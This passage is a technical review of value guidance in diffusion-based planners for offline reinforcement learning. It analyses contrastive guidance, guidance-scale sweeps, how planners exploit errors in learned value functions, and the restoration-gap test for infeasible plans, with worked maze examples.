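| 0.001 | 1.05 | 1.72 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.10 |

With weak guidance, the squared-error network is within about 5% of the exact answer. With strong guidance, it pushes almost 100 times too weakly when the plan looks like a left-hand route and 10 times too strongly when the plan is already almost certainly on the right, so most of the excess push comes after the sampler has settled on the better route.

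Classifier guidance in image generation does not have this flaw. A classifier trained on noisy images learns the logarithm of the probability of a class given the noisy image, which is the quantity that exact guidance requires. Diffuser replaced the classifier with a network that predicts a number, and lost this property with the change of loss. Lu, Chen and colleagues proposed contrastive energy prediction to restore it. Written for plans, the training procedure is:

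1. Draw $K$ clean plans $\tau^0_1, \dots, \tau^0_K$ from the data and add noise of the same level to each.
2. Give each clean plan a label equal to its share of the total $\sum_j e^{\omega\mathcal{J}(\tau^0_j)}$.
3. Train a network $f_\phi$ on the noisy plans so that its softmax shares match those labels.

The loss is a cross-entropy:

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{\omega\mathcal{J}(\tau^0_k)}}{\sum_j e^{\omega\mathcal{J}(\tau^0_j)}}\,\log\frac{e^{f_\phi(\tau^i_k)}}{\sum_j e^{f_\phi(\tau^i_j)}}$$

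The network only has to get the differences between plans right, because adding a constant to $f_\phi$ changes neither the loss nor the gradient. Lu, Chen and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and network capacity, training with unnormalised labels gives exactly the right gradient for any $K$ above 1. Those labels can become enormous when a few samples have very high returns, so the researchers trained with the normalised version above, which has a slight bias that shrinks as $K$ grows.

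In two-dimensional tests, contrastive training matched the target distribution better than both squared-error guidance and evaluating the value at the estimated clean sample. Its advantage was largest when the equivalent of $\omega$ was large, as the expansion predicts. On image generation, it performed about as well as classifier guidance, which is also exact in the ideal case.

For reinforcement learning, Lu, Chen and colleagues used the method to guide a model that generates one action at a time. It averaged 86.6 on the nine D4RL locomotion datasets, compared with 75.3 for Diffuser in their table. On AntMaze it averaged 78.3, compared with 74.2 for the best earlier method in the table. These scores don't isolate the effect of the loss, because Diffuser generates whole plans and uses a different kind of value function. Diffusion-QL, which also generates single actions, averaged 86.3 on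 locomotion without exact guidance, but it also chose among 50 candidate actions and averaged 75.6 without that choice. *Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later reused the contrastive approach to train separate guides for states, actions and next states.

### Does the error grow with the size of the plan?

Lee and Choi argue that the squared-error objective explains why guided plans leave the data manifold, and that the problem worsens in high dimensions. They define the guidance gap as the distance between the exact intermediate guidance and the gradient of the squared-error optimum, with $\omega = 1$. For a plan with $d$ entries and any value function that isn't constant, their proposition states that some noisy plan $\tau^i$ has a gap of at least

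$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_i}}\sqrt{d}$$

where $c$ is positive and doesn't depend on $d$.

The Gaussian example shows that the proposition is false as stated. There, the distribution of clean plans given a noisy one is Gaussian, and its covariance does not depend on the noisy plan. For a linear value function, the return therefore has the same conditional variance for every noisy plan, and all the higher terms in the expansion are zero. The gap between the exact guidance and the squared-error guidance is then zero for every noisy plan and in every dimension, even though the value function isn't constant.

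The error lies in two steps of the proof. The proof writes the gap as the length of an average of noise vectors $\epsilon$, divided by $\sqrt{1-\alpha_i}$, in which each vector has the weight

$$\delta = \frac{e^{\mathcal{J}}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\mathcal{J}}]} - \mathcal{J}$$

The first term of this weight averages exactly 1, so the weight's mean is $1 - \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{J}]$. This is negative whenever the expected return exceeds 1, although Lee and Choi claim, citing Jensen's inequality, that the mean is always positive. The sign doesn't matter, because adding a constant to every return changes the mean of $\delta$ but leaves both gradients unchanged.

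The other faulty step uses the fact that a noise vector with $d$ entries has a length of about $\sqrt{d}$, but an average of long vectors pointing in different directions can still be short. If the entries of $\epsilon$ are independent with variance 1, as the proof assumes, the length of $\mathbb{E}[\delta\epsilon]$ cannot exceed the standard deviation of $\delta$, however large $d$ is. The gap can therefore grow as $\sqrt{d}$ only if the standard deviation of $\delta$ grows at least that fast. Adding plan entries that don't affect the return would increase $d$ and leave the gap unchanged.

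The gap does grow as $\sqrt{d}$ if the return is a sum of many similar, independent and nonlinear contributions, one for each entry of the plan, because each entry then adds about the same amount to the squared gap. But the guidance grows at the same rate in this case, so the gap stays a constant fraction of it. Long plans can also have more uncertain returns, which would increase the higher terms in the expansion. This effect would come from the spread in returns and depend on the task.

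The proposition also does not explain why plans leave the manifold. Both gradients are proportional to differences between averages of the clean plans that could have produced the noisy one. For the squared-error optimum,

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{J}\,|\,\tau^i] = \frac{\sqrt{\alpha_i}}{1-\alpha_i}\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\tau^0, \mathcal{J}\,\big|\,\tau^i\big)$$

so its direction is the one in which candidate clean plans with higher returns differ from the rest. Lee and Choi assume that clean plans lie in a flat subspace. Under that assumption both gradients lie in the subspace, and so does the gap between them. An ideal squared-error network would misjudge how far to move along the data, but it would not push plans off the subspace.

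A trained value network can have a large gradient in directions that its training data barely constrain. Real manifolds are also curved, so a straight line between two good plans can leave the manifold. Lee and Choi's broader view that inaccurate guidance drives plans off the manifold is therefore still plausible, but the evidence for it comes from their experiments. Their correction method, LoMAP, projects each guided sample back toward nearby recorded trajectories and does not rely on the proposition.

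### Choosing a peak and overshooting it

A Gaussian cloud has one peak, so guidance can only shift it. Goli and colleagues illustrate guidance on a two-peaked distribution, an equal mixture of Gaussians centred at −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. They use the mixture's exact score, so the example has no score error. Their guide is the gradient of the log-density of the right-hand Gaussian, $-(x-1)/0.25$, applied at every noise level. In their plots, guidance shifts and skews the distribution in the middle of denoising, and the sampler ends in the right-hand peak more often.

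The exact tilted distribution for this guide puts 98.2% of its weight in a narrower peak at +1 and 1.8% in a peak at 0. Because the guide is the same at all noise levels, it is far too strong early in sampling. At $\alpha_i = 0.1$ and $x = -1$, its strength is 8, while the exact intermediate guidance is about 0.46. This does little harm in this example because the guide pushes samples toward the middle of the right-hand peak, and the push disappears once they arrive there.

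A value function that keeps rising has no such stopping point. If the guide in this example is replaced by the linear value $\mathcal{J}(x) = x$, exact tilting moves both peaks to the right by $0.25\omega$ and multiplies the odds of the right-hand peak by $e^{2\omega}$:

| $\omega$ | Weight in the right-hand peak | Centre of that peak | Distance from its original centre, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
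| 0 | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 88% | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 98% | 1.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 3.5 | 5 |

Weak guidance mostly selects the better of two options in the data, which is what planning requires. By $\omega = 2$, nearly all samples follow the better option. Each further unit of $\omega$ moves the samples another half a standard deviation beyond the recorded data, even when the score, gradient and sampler are exact.

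## How does guidance exploit errors in the value function?

A planner cannot measure the real return of a plan before executing it, so it relies on a network's prediction, $\mathcal{J}_\phi(\tau)$. The tilted distribution has this prediction in its exponent, so a plan that the network overrates by 1 gets $e^\omega$ times the weight it should. A better sampler cannot fix this, because the extra weight is part of the target distribution.

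### Gradients outside the recorded data

Janner and colleagues trained Diffuser's return predictor with a loss that constrains its values on noisy copies of the recorded plans, but constrains its gradient only indirectly. Suppose every recorded plan has zero mismatch $z$ between its positions and velocities, and a return equal to its running speed $x$. Then $x$ and $x + 5z$ both fit the clean recorded plans perfectly, but the gradient of $x + 5z$ also pushes plans toward mismatch.

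Noise in the training inputs helps, because it moves $z$ away from zero without changing the return. If the noisy copies have standard deviation $s$ in some direction, a slope error of $b$ in that direction adds $b^2s^2$ to the loss. An error of 5 adds 25 when $s = 1$ but only 0.25 when $s = 0.1$, so training corrects wrong slopes much better at high noise than at low noise.

Small slope errors in many directions are harder to remove. A hopper plan in Diffuser has 448 entries. Suppose the true return rises at a rate of 1 along one direction, and the network adds a false slope of 0.1 in each of the other 447. At $s = 0.1$, the false slopes together add only 0.045 to the loss, which is easy to miss if returns differ by about 1 between plans. But a small step along the gradient raises the predicted return in proportion to the sum of the squared slopes. The true direction contributes 1 to this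 sum and the false ones 4.47, so 82% of the predicted improvement is false. The denoising network then removes part of the false movement if the plan is still close enough to the data for the score to be accurate.

The value function's training loss does not constrain its output outside the region covered by noisy copies of the training trajectories. The output there depends on the network's architecture and on randomness in training. The diffusion model was trained on the same trajectories, so its score is also unreliable there. The value function's gradient therefore tends to be wrong in the same places where the score fails to pull the plan back toward the data.

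### Why the errors become overestimates

The network's errors may be too high as often as too low, but guidance favours the plans with errors on the high side. Let $R(\tau)$ be the real return, and let $\mathbb{E}_\omega$ be an average over the exact tilted distribution. Differentiating the averages with respect to $\omega$ gives

$$\frac{d}{d\omega}\mathbb{E}_\omega[\mathcal{J}_\phi] = \mathrm{Var}_\omega[\mathcal{J}_\phi], \qquad \frac{d}{d\omega}\mathbb{E}_\omega[R] = \mathrm{Cov}_\omega(R, \mathcal{J}_\phi)$$

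Under exact sampling, the average predicted return never falls as $\omega$ grows, because its rate of change is a variance, which cannot be negative. The average real return rises only while predicted and real returns are positively correlated among the plans sampled at the current $\omega$. A network can predict returns well across the recordings even if its predictions are negatively correlated with real returns among the plans sampled under strong guidance.

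Guidance raises predicted returns more than real returns even when the network has no overall bias. Suppose that, among unguided plans, real returns have variance 1 and the network's errors average zero, have variance 0.25 and are unrelated to the real return. When guidance is weak, each unit of $\omega$ then raises the average prediction by 1.25 and the average real return by 1. The extra 0.25 in the prediction comes from favouring plans whose errors happen to be positive. *Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same tendency in offline reinforcement learning generally, where overestimated values lead learned policies to favour actions outside the data.

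### A wall-crossing plan under exact sampling

In a hypothetical maze, a plan for moving a ball can follow a corridor around a wall or cross through the wall. The recordings contain no crossings, but the diffusion model still gives them 1/1000 of the weight it gives corridor plans. The value network predicts a return of 1 for a corridor plan and 2 for a crossing, perhaps because shorter recorded routes earned more. When executed, a corridor plan earns 1, but a crossing leaves the ball against the wall and earns 0.

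The sampler in this example is exact. The odds of a crossing are

$$\frac{1 \cdot e^{2\omega}}{1000 \cdot e^{\omega}} = \frac{e^\omega}{1000}$$

| $\omega$ | Plans that cross the wall | Average predicted return | Average real return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2% | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 13% | 1.13 | 0.87 |
| 6.9 | 50% | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 75% | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 96% | 1.96 | 0.04 |

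The predictions alone would make $\omega = 10$ look like the best setting, although almost every plan fails there. The share of samples with crossings rises fairly suddenly, from 10% at $\omega = 4.7$ to 90% at $\omega = 9.1$.

If unguided plans are $K$ times as likely to use the corridor as to cross, and the network predicts $\Delta$ more for crossings, the two kinds of plan become equally common at

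$$\omega^* = \frac{\ln K}{\Delta}$$

If the diffusion model produced crossings a thousand times less often, with $K = 1{,}000{,}000$, the threshold would only double to 13.8. Halving the network's overestimate $\Delta$ would also double it. A large improvement in the diffusion model therefore allows only a modest increase in safe guidance strength, unless it makes crossings impossible. If the network correctly predicted 0 for crossings, guidance would help remove them, and even with the original diffusion model only about 0.005% of plans would cross at $\omega = 3$.

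A planner that replans at every step samples from this distribution many times. At $\omega = 3$, each plan has a 2% chance of crossing the wall, so the chance that at least one of 50 independent plans crosses it is about 63%. One bad plan may do little harm if the planner executes only its first action, but near the wall that action could drive the agent into it.

Guidance cannot help in this maze, because all corridor plans earn the same return. A more realistic maze would have a slow corridor and a fast one. Suppose 90% of unguided plans take the slow corridor, 9.9% take the fast one and 0.1% cross the wall. The value network correctly predicts a return of 0 for slow plans and 1 for fast ones, but it wrongly predicts 2 for plans that cross the wall, which actually earn 0.

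| $\omega$ | Slow | Fast | Through the wall | Predicted return | Real return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 53% | 43% | 3% | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 3.4 | 19% | 62% | 19% | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 0.4% | 20% | 80% | 1.80 | 0.20 |

As the guidance scale increases, real return now rises, peaks at $\omega = 3.4$, and then falls. At the peak, 19% of plans cross the wall, so the scale with the best real return still involves exploitation. Beyond it, the added loss from crossings exceeds the added gain from choosing the fast corridor.

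### Value errors and dynamics errors

The wall example leaves open what exactly the network got wrong. If a ball really could follow the planned states, it would arrive early and might well earn 2. In that case the network predicted the reward of the planned states correctly, and the fault is that those states cannot occur. Writing $P(\tau)$ for the reward along the states and actions as planned separates the two kinds of error:

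$$\mathcal{J}_\phi(\tau) - R(\tau) = \underbrace{\mathcal{J}_\phi(\tau) - P(\tau)}_{\text{value error}} + \underbrace{P(\tau) - R(\tau)}_{\text{dynamics error, in units of return}}$$

Unlike the crossing, another rare plan takes a physically possible route into a dead end. Suppose the network predicts 2 for this plan too.

| | Crossing the wall | Driving into the dead end |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted return $\mathcal{J}_\phi$ | 2 | 2 |
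| Reward along the plan as written, $P$ | 2 | 0 |
| Real return $R$ | 0 | 0 |
| Value error | 0 | 2 |
| Dynamics error | 2 | 0 |

If the two plans have the same prior weight, guidance increases their frequency at the same rate, and a plot of real return against $\omega$ looks the same for both. Checking the planned transitions in a simulator would detect only the crossing, while a more accurate reward prediction would correct only the dead end.

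More training on the same recordings would not teach a network that crossings fail. Every recorded trajectory is feasible, so the reward along its states is the reward the system collected, and $P = R$ throughout the data. Only examples of failed plans, or an explicit check against the dynamics, could reveal the difference between $P$ and $R$.

The sum $P$ is easy to compute when the reward is a known function of state and action, but it must cover the same period as the prediction. If the network also predicts rewards after the end of the plan, the comparison must account for them. The real return $R$ must come from executing the whole plan without replanning, because later plans may correct an early mistake, and $R$ would then no longer be the return of the plan that the network scored.

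It is hard to identify the cause of poor performance using returns alone, as an experiment by Janner and colleagues shows. They used Diffuser as a dynamics model inside MPPI, a conventional planner that samples many action sequences and weights them by their predicted return. The combination did no better than random. MPPI may have exploited errors in Diffuser's dynamics. But in their maze tests, MPPI scored between 5.1 and 41.2 even with the true dynamics, so it can also fail when there are no model errors to exploit.

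Guidance can also produce infeasible plans when the guide is correct, as in the policy-evaluation work by Goli and colleagues, where theory determines both the guide and its strength. A drop in return at high $\omega$ is therefore weak evidence of value exploitation unless the experiment also measures predicted return.

### What a guidance scale means in practice

Whether Diffuser's scale of 0.1 is small compared with the thresholds in the maze examples depends on the units of the return. At $\omega = 0.1$, a difference of 10 in predicted return multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring plan by 2.7. Such differences are plausible in the locomotion tasks, where a system collects reward at every step.

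The exception, hopper medium-expert, has a scale of 0.0001, so the same change in odds requires a difference of 10,000 in predicted return. Janner and colleagues discounted later rewards by 0.997 per step, so a return cannot exceed about 333 times the largest reward per step. A return of 10,000 would need a reward of 30 at every step, roughly ten times what a well-trained hopper receives. If the network predicts returns in these raw units, guidance had almost no effect on this dataset, where Diffuser scored 103.3. Half of the dataset comes from an expert, so a planner that mostly imitates the data could plausibly do well. Janner and colleagues do not explain the smaller scale or report a sweep of $\omega$ on any dataset.

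The strength of guidance also depends on software settings that papers often leave out. Hugging Face's Diffuser example applies the value gradient twice at each noise level, "to match the original implementation". If the gradient barely changes between the two applications, a scale of 0.1 has about the same effect as a single application at 0.2. With zero applications, the same script samples plans from the diffusion model alone.

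The guided sampler in DI-engine, an open-source reinforcement-learning library, has a default scale of 0.001, a hundredth of the value in Diffuser's paper. One setting turns the gradient off below a chosen noise level, so the last denoising steps run without guidance, but its default of 0 keeps guidance on throughout. Another setting controls whether the gradient shrinks with the noise of each step. Without that shrinkage, the same nominal scale produces much larger guidance steps late in denoising, where the network's gradients are least reliable. The library's default sampling function also adds only half the usual noise at each step, so the plans are more alike and no longer follow the tilted distribution.

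Switching guidance off near the end of sampling can help because low-noise training constrains the value gradient poorly, and because the denoiser can restore consistency between states and actions during unguided steps. However, this reduces control over the final plan. It also cannot fix a crossing set early in sampling, because the last steps make only small corrections.

### Return as the scale varies

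Published sweeps report a rise and fall in return, a steady rise, or no trend, depending on the method and the range of scales.

*Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a rise and fall on all four of its test tasks. Its planner generates intermediate goals with classifier-free guidance. The sampler combines two noise predictions, one with the desired condition $c$ as an input and one without:

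$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(\tau^i) + \omega\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, c) - \epsilon_\theta(\tau^i)\big)$$

A guidance scale of $\omega = 1$ gives ordinary conditional sampling. Performance improved substantially as the scale rose from 1, peaked at about 3 on locomotion tasks and at 5 on manipulation tasks, and fell beyond those values. The paper suggests that manipulation needs stronger guidance because only a narrow set of movements works, while strong guidance in navigation may leave too little variety among the subgoals. The explanation based on variety is a hypothesis, and the sweep of returns does not test whether value errors or infeasible subgoals caused the decline instead.

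*Diffusion Self-Weighted Guidance for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar pattern when the guide is the gradient of $\log\phi$, where $\phi$ is a learned weight that is larger for better samples. The method evaluates $\phi$ on the estimated clean sample. Multiplying the gradient by a scale $\rho$ is the same as raising the weight to the power $\rho$, so $\rho$ corresponds to $\omega$ and $\log\phi$ to the value function.

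To test how much the scale mattered, the experiment used the same fixed $\rho$ for all tasks in the D4RL locomotion and AntMaze suites. Scores were generally best at $\rho = 10$ or 15, and lower below 5 and above 20. The paper attributes the drop above 20 to out-of-distribution samples. That fits the three-route example, but scores could also drop if the samples stayed near the data and the learned weight was too high for some of them.

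In *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) report that more guidance reliably improved performance across their offline reinforcement-learning tasks. Their method, CFGRL, uses classifier-free guidance and can work without an explicitly learned value function.

This may be partly because classifier-free guidance limits how much a plan can gain, whereas a network that predicts a return has no such limit. Exact classifier-free guidance samples in proportion to $p(\tau)\,p(c|\tau)^\omega$, so $\omega$ multiplies a log probability, which cannot exceed zero. In the two-route maze, a crossing has 1/1000 of the corridor's weight. If a corridor plan satisfies the condition with probability 0.5, a crossing can gain at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ over it, and the threshold is about 10 instead of 6.9. At a probability of 0.9, the threshold rises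 to about 66.

The ceiling holds only if both noise predictions are exact. Trained predictions have separate errors, and their difference may not be the gradient of any log-probability. The subgoal planner's inverted U also shows that classifier-free guidance can be too strong in practice. The results of Frans and colleagues show that the useful range of scales can be wide, but not that it is unlimited, because a steady rise over one range is consistent with a peak at a higher scale.

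*MetaDiffuser* (2023), whose planner adapts to new tasks from context and also uses classifier-free guidance, tested five scales from 1.2 to 2.0 in six environments and found no clear trend. On one walking task, the return ranged from 362.6 to 375.0 across scales, while the reported spread at each scale was about 25 to 30. On a task in which a half-cheetah must run in a given direction, all five results fell between 932 and 937. Although the tasks differ, all five scales are below the scales of 3 and 5 at which the subgoal planner's performance peaked, so these flat results give little information about strong guidance.

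### Tuning and hand-written guides

Many comparisons report results at one tuned guidance scale instead of a curve across scales. *On the Guidance of Flow Matching* (2025) studies guidance for flow-matching models, which are closely related to diffusion models and learn a velocity field that carries noise to data. In its D4RL locomotion experiments, one guidance method had four settings to tune: the scale on the predicted return (0.1, 1 or 10), an assumed standard deviation (four options), the schedule (constant or decaying), and another scale (three options). A full search would cover 72 combinations. The planning models trained for 100,000 steps and the value network for 10,000.

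Searching for the best guidance scale requires a measure of quality. Predicted return is unsuitable because it tends to rise with the scale whether or not the plans work. Measuring real return requires running the system, which offline reinforcement learning is meant to avoid. A method that works well only in a narrow range of scales can therefore score well on a simulated benchmark but be difficult to tune on a real robot.

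Jeon, Min and Park (2025), in *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner*, describe this tuning problem for hand-written guides. In their gold-picking tasks, a ball must collect gold that lies off the shortest path through a maze. The best guidance strength varied between tasks on the same map, depending on how far the gold lay from the route the unguided model would have taken. They used strengths of 62.5 for the gold mazes, 100 for a robot arm and 0.1 for AntMaze, but these numbers multiply different guide functions, so they aren't directly comparable.

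The gold task also shows that a guide can be wrong without any learning. The ball needs to reach the gold only once, so the true objective depends on the closest point of the path. For the gradient, however, the guide adds up the distance to the gold over every step:

$$\mathcal{J}(\tau) = -\sum_i \|s_i - s_{\text{gold}}\|$$

A guide that sums the negative distance to the gold over every step can score a failed plan higher than a successful one. If we ignore the fixed start and goal, a 384-step plan that touches the gold once and is 3 units away at every other step scores −1,149. A plan that stays half a unit away throughout scores −192, although it never comes within the task's threshold of 0.3. A larger guidance scale strengthens this bias toward the failed plan. Jeon and colleagues use the true objective to choose among finished plans, which limits the damage if at least one candidate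 reaches the gold.

They also analyse a guide with a narrow peak on the subspace that contains the data and a wider peak off it. Their proposition is that guidance from pure noise ends at the wide, infeasible peak, while guidance from a slightly noised unguided plan ends at the narrow one. The advice to start near a realistic plan is reasonable, but the claim about the final plan holds only if the score is imperfect or the sampler stops early. If the data lie exactly on a subspace, the exact score's pull toward it grows without limit as the noise vanishes, so it would eventually overcome any bounded guide.

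### Dynamics error as the scale varies

Jackson, Matthews and colleagues (2024), in *Policy-Guided Diffusion*, come closest to measuring how guidance strength affects feasibility. They use their diffusion model to generate artificial trajectories for training another learner, not to plan. They guide these trajectories toward the actions a given target policy would take, using the gradient of the actions' log-probability under that policy, scaled by $\lambda$. This guidance directly changes only the actions, because gradients with respect to noisy states take a lot of computation and can be erratic.

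In one experiment, diffusion models trained on the half-cheetah medium dataset were guided toward three policies, which had learned from random, medium and expert data. As $\lambda$ increased, the probability of the generated actions under each policy rose steadily. This probability measures how well the plans satisfy the guide, as predicted return does when a value function is the guide.

Dynamics error is the squared distance between the states in a generated trajectory and the states the real simulator reaches when it starts from the same first state and applies the whole action sequence. Small errors can accumulate in this measure, unlike in the one-step error used by Lee and Choi. Each test used 2,048 trajectories and 16 steps. At $\lambda = 1$, guided diffusion had a much lower error than PETS, a conventional model that predicts one step at a time with a group of networks. The error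 of guided diffusion was similar for all three target policies, while that of PETS was much higher for the random and expert policies than for the medium one.

But they plotted dynamics error only at $\lambda = 1$, which they chose because it was enough to match the action probabilities of PETS. The experiment therefore shows that moderate guidance can keep dynamics error low, but not how the error changes with $\lambda$. They write that tuning $\lambda$ can avoid high dynamics error when the target policy is far from the one that collected the data, which implies that they expect the error to grow with $\lambda$.

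Returns are available at two guidance scales, for policies trained on the generated data. With the learner TD3+BC, the average score over nine locomotion datasets was 41.1 without guidance and 49.5 at $\lambda = 1$, compared with 44.5 for training on the real data. With IQL, the corresponding scores were 47.0, 47.9 and 46.9. Two scales are too few to show whether returns peak at some scale. These are also the policies' returns, so they can improve even if some of the generated trajectories are infeasible.

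Jackson and colleagues found that three changes to the sampler reduced dynamics error, though they give no figures for the individual effects. They weakened guidance in the later denoising steps, computed the gradient on the estimated clean trajectory, and rescaled the gradient to length 1. Rescaling stops a falsely steep slope from causing a huge step, but it would not fix a gradient that points in the wrong direction. In the hopper example with 447 small false slopes, 82% of the predicted improvement would still be false after rescaling.

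Their policy guide also lacks the main weakness behind value exploitation, since a value network's output can keep rising far outside the data. For TD3+BC, for instance, they modelled the policy as a Gaussian around its chosen action, so the guide pulls each sampled action toward that choice and fades as the action reaches it. Low dynamics error with a policy guide may therefore not carry over to a value guide.

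None of these experiments plots predicted return, dynamics error and real return together against the guidance scale. The sweeps of return show that guidance can be too strong, but not why, and the dynamics-error measurements come from a single scale and a different kind of guide. Separating the causes would take a sweep that holds the diffusion model, value network, starting states and random seeds fixed and records, at each scale, the predicted return, the reward along the plan as written, the one-step dynamics error and the return from executing the plan. If infeasible plans were the main cause, the planned reward would rise with the predicted return while dynamics error grew. If value errors were the main cause, dynamics error would stay near its unguided level while the planned reward fell further below the predicted return.

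## Can the diffusion model detect its own infeasible plans?

Checking a plan's transitions takes a simulator or a map of the walls, and an offline planner may have neither. In 2023, Lee and colleagues proposed using the diffusion model itself as the test, since it learned only from feasible trajectories. They add noise to a finished plan, use the model to remove the noise, and treat the plan as suspect if the rebuilt version is very different. They call the average difference the restoration gap.

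The gap depends only on what the diffusion model has learned, so it can catch plans that the model rarely generates without guidance but that strong guidance tends to produce. It is less able to catch faults that the unguided model often produces, because the model tends to rebuild those too.

### Computing the gap

The test has five steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every entry of the plan.
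2. Denoise the result with the diffusion model alone, without a value gradient.
3. Measure the Euclidean distance between the rebuilt plan and the original.
4. Repeat with new noise and average the distances.
5. Label the plan infeasible if the average exceeds a threshold $b$.

In symbols, the gap is

$$\text{gap}_\sigma(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[\,\|\tau - \text{restore}_\sigma(\tau + \sigma\epsilon)\|_2\,\big]$$

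Here the plan keeps its full size and only the noise grows. In the notation of the training formula, $\sigma = \sqrt{(1-\alpha_i)/\alpha_i}$.

Diffuser can join familiar pieces into new plans, so Lee and colleagues expect it to reconstruct a feasible plan closely even if the whole plan is new, because each part resembles the training data. A plan that breaks a physical constraint lies outside the training distribution, so the model should replace it with a different one.

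Lee and colleagues set the noise level at 0.9, where 0 is a clean plan and 1 is pure noise. In the large maze, Diffuser uses 256 denoising steps, so restoration starts at about step 230. Under a cosine schedule, a common way to space the noise levels, $\sigma$ is about 6.4 at that step. The instructions for their code use 10 restorations per plan in this maze. Ten restorations of 230 steps take about nine times as much computation as generating the plan.

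### An error bound with demanding assumptions

Lee and colleagues support the threshold with a proposition about the length of the score. Suppose the score has length at most $C$ on every feasible plan and at least $C + \Delta_s$ on every infeasible one, at every noise level. For a plan with $d$ entries, let

$$q = \sqrt{d + 2\sqrt{d\ln(1/\delta)} + 2\ln(1/\delta)}$$

The proposition states that if

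$$\Delta_s \ge \frac{2(\sqrt{d} + q)}{\sigma}$$

then the threshold $b = \sigma(C\sigma + \sqrt{d} + q)$ mislabels plans of either kind with probability at most $2\delta$. The published statement also allows any larger threshold. That can't be right, since a high enough threshold would pass every infeasible plan, and the proof itself uses the value above.

A plan for the large maze has $d = 2304$. With $\delta = 0.01$, $\sqrt{d}$ is 48 and $q$ is about 50.2, so the two groups' scores must differ in length by about $196/\sigma$. On an ordinary noisy plan, the score is roughly the predicted noise divided by $\sigma$. Since 2,304 entries of unit noise have a length of about 48, the score's usual length is about $48/\sigma$, a quarter of the required difference. The required difference shrinks as $\sigma$ grows, which is why Lee and colleagues conclude that strong noise is better, but the usual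 length shrinks at the same rate.

The threshold is also impractically high, at no less than $98\sigma$. If every entry of a plan lies between −1 and 1, two plans can be at most 96 apart, so the test would never flag anything when $\sigma$ is 1 or more.

The assumption about scores can fail even for a perfect model. In the earlier example of two recorded routes around an obstacle at 0, the score is $(\tanh(x/\sigma^2) - x)/\sigma^2$. The score is zero at the centre of the obstacle at every noise level, so the infeasible route has a score of smaller magnitude than the recorded routes do.

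The proof wrongly assumes that many long contributions to the score must add up to a long vector, as does the later proof by Lee and Choi. It also applies an assumption about finished plans to the partly denoised plans that the sampler visits. The score removes the noise added in step 1 from those plans, but the proof counts that noise as error, which is one reason the bound is so loose.

Lee and colleagues do not report measuring the score's length on either kind of plan, so the case for the restoration gap depends on their experiments.

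### Evidence from the large maze

In their main test, Lee and colleagues sampled Diffuser plans in the large maze and grouped them by whether they passed through a wall. In their histograms, the wall-crossing plans had larger restoration gaps, and the gap separated the two groups better than the realism and rarity scores did.

They also compared the gap with a discriminator, a network trained to tell recorded plans from generated ones, which separated the groups less well. They explain that the discriminator focuses more on local transitions than on a plan's overall structure. This weakness is surprising in a feasibility test, since a single bad transition makes a plan infeasible. Their explanation suggests that the gap's advantage comes partly from judging a route's overall shape.

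Histograms do not give a detector's error rate, which matters a great deal when faults are rare. Suppose 5% of plans cross a wall, and a threshold catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of the good plans. Only about a third of the flagged plans would actually cross a wall. Discarding every flagged plan would still cut the share of crossings among the remaining plans from 5% to about 0.6%, which may be worthwhile if new plans are quick to generate.

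The noise level had a moderate effect. Lee and colleagues tried 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the gap tracked planning performance best at 0.9. Among the 10% of plans with the highest scores on each measure, the gap did better than realism and rarity at all four levels.

Evidence from other tasks consists of selected examples. High-gap half-cheetah plans had unstable landings, while low-gap plans let the robot land steadily and travel farther. The jumping robot arms described earlier also came from high-gap plans. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they analyzed detection only in the maze, where a plan is clearly bad if it crosses a wall. They leave harder tasks such as block stacking to future work.

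### What the gap responds to

The two-route example shows what the test can and cannot detect. The table gives the exact restoration gap for a plan that follows a recorded route at $x = +1$ and a plan that goes through the obstacle at $x = 0$. The first two result columns assume a model that has learned the recorded routes perfectly. The last column assumes a model that wrongly sends 5% of its plans through the obstacle.

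| Noise $\sigma$ | Recorded route | Through the obstacle | Through the obstacle, flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

With little noise, the noisy plan stays close to the original, so the flawed model rebuilds the crossing almost perfectly and the test misses it. With a lot of noise, the model often rebuilds the recorded route on the opposite side of the obstacle, so a good plan looks nearly as bad as an infeasible one. The test works best at intermediate noise, around 0.5 in this example.

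If the model's error is large, no noise level helps. Suppose 90% of the model's plans go through the obstacle. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the crossing has a gap of about 0.07 and the recorded route has a gap of about 0.6, so the test would accept the bad plan and reject the good one. This could happen in practice, because the wall-crossing counts described earlier suggest that Diffuser's crossings are concentrated in certain start-goal pairs.

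The calculation does not depend on what lies at $x = 0$. If it were an open shortcut that appears in 5% of plans, the last column would apply unchanged. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the shortcut would have a gap of 0.85, compared with about 0.1 for a common route, and the test would flag a feasible plan. The gap measures how typical a plan is under the model, so a wall crossing and a rare shortcut can have the same gap.

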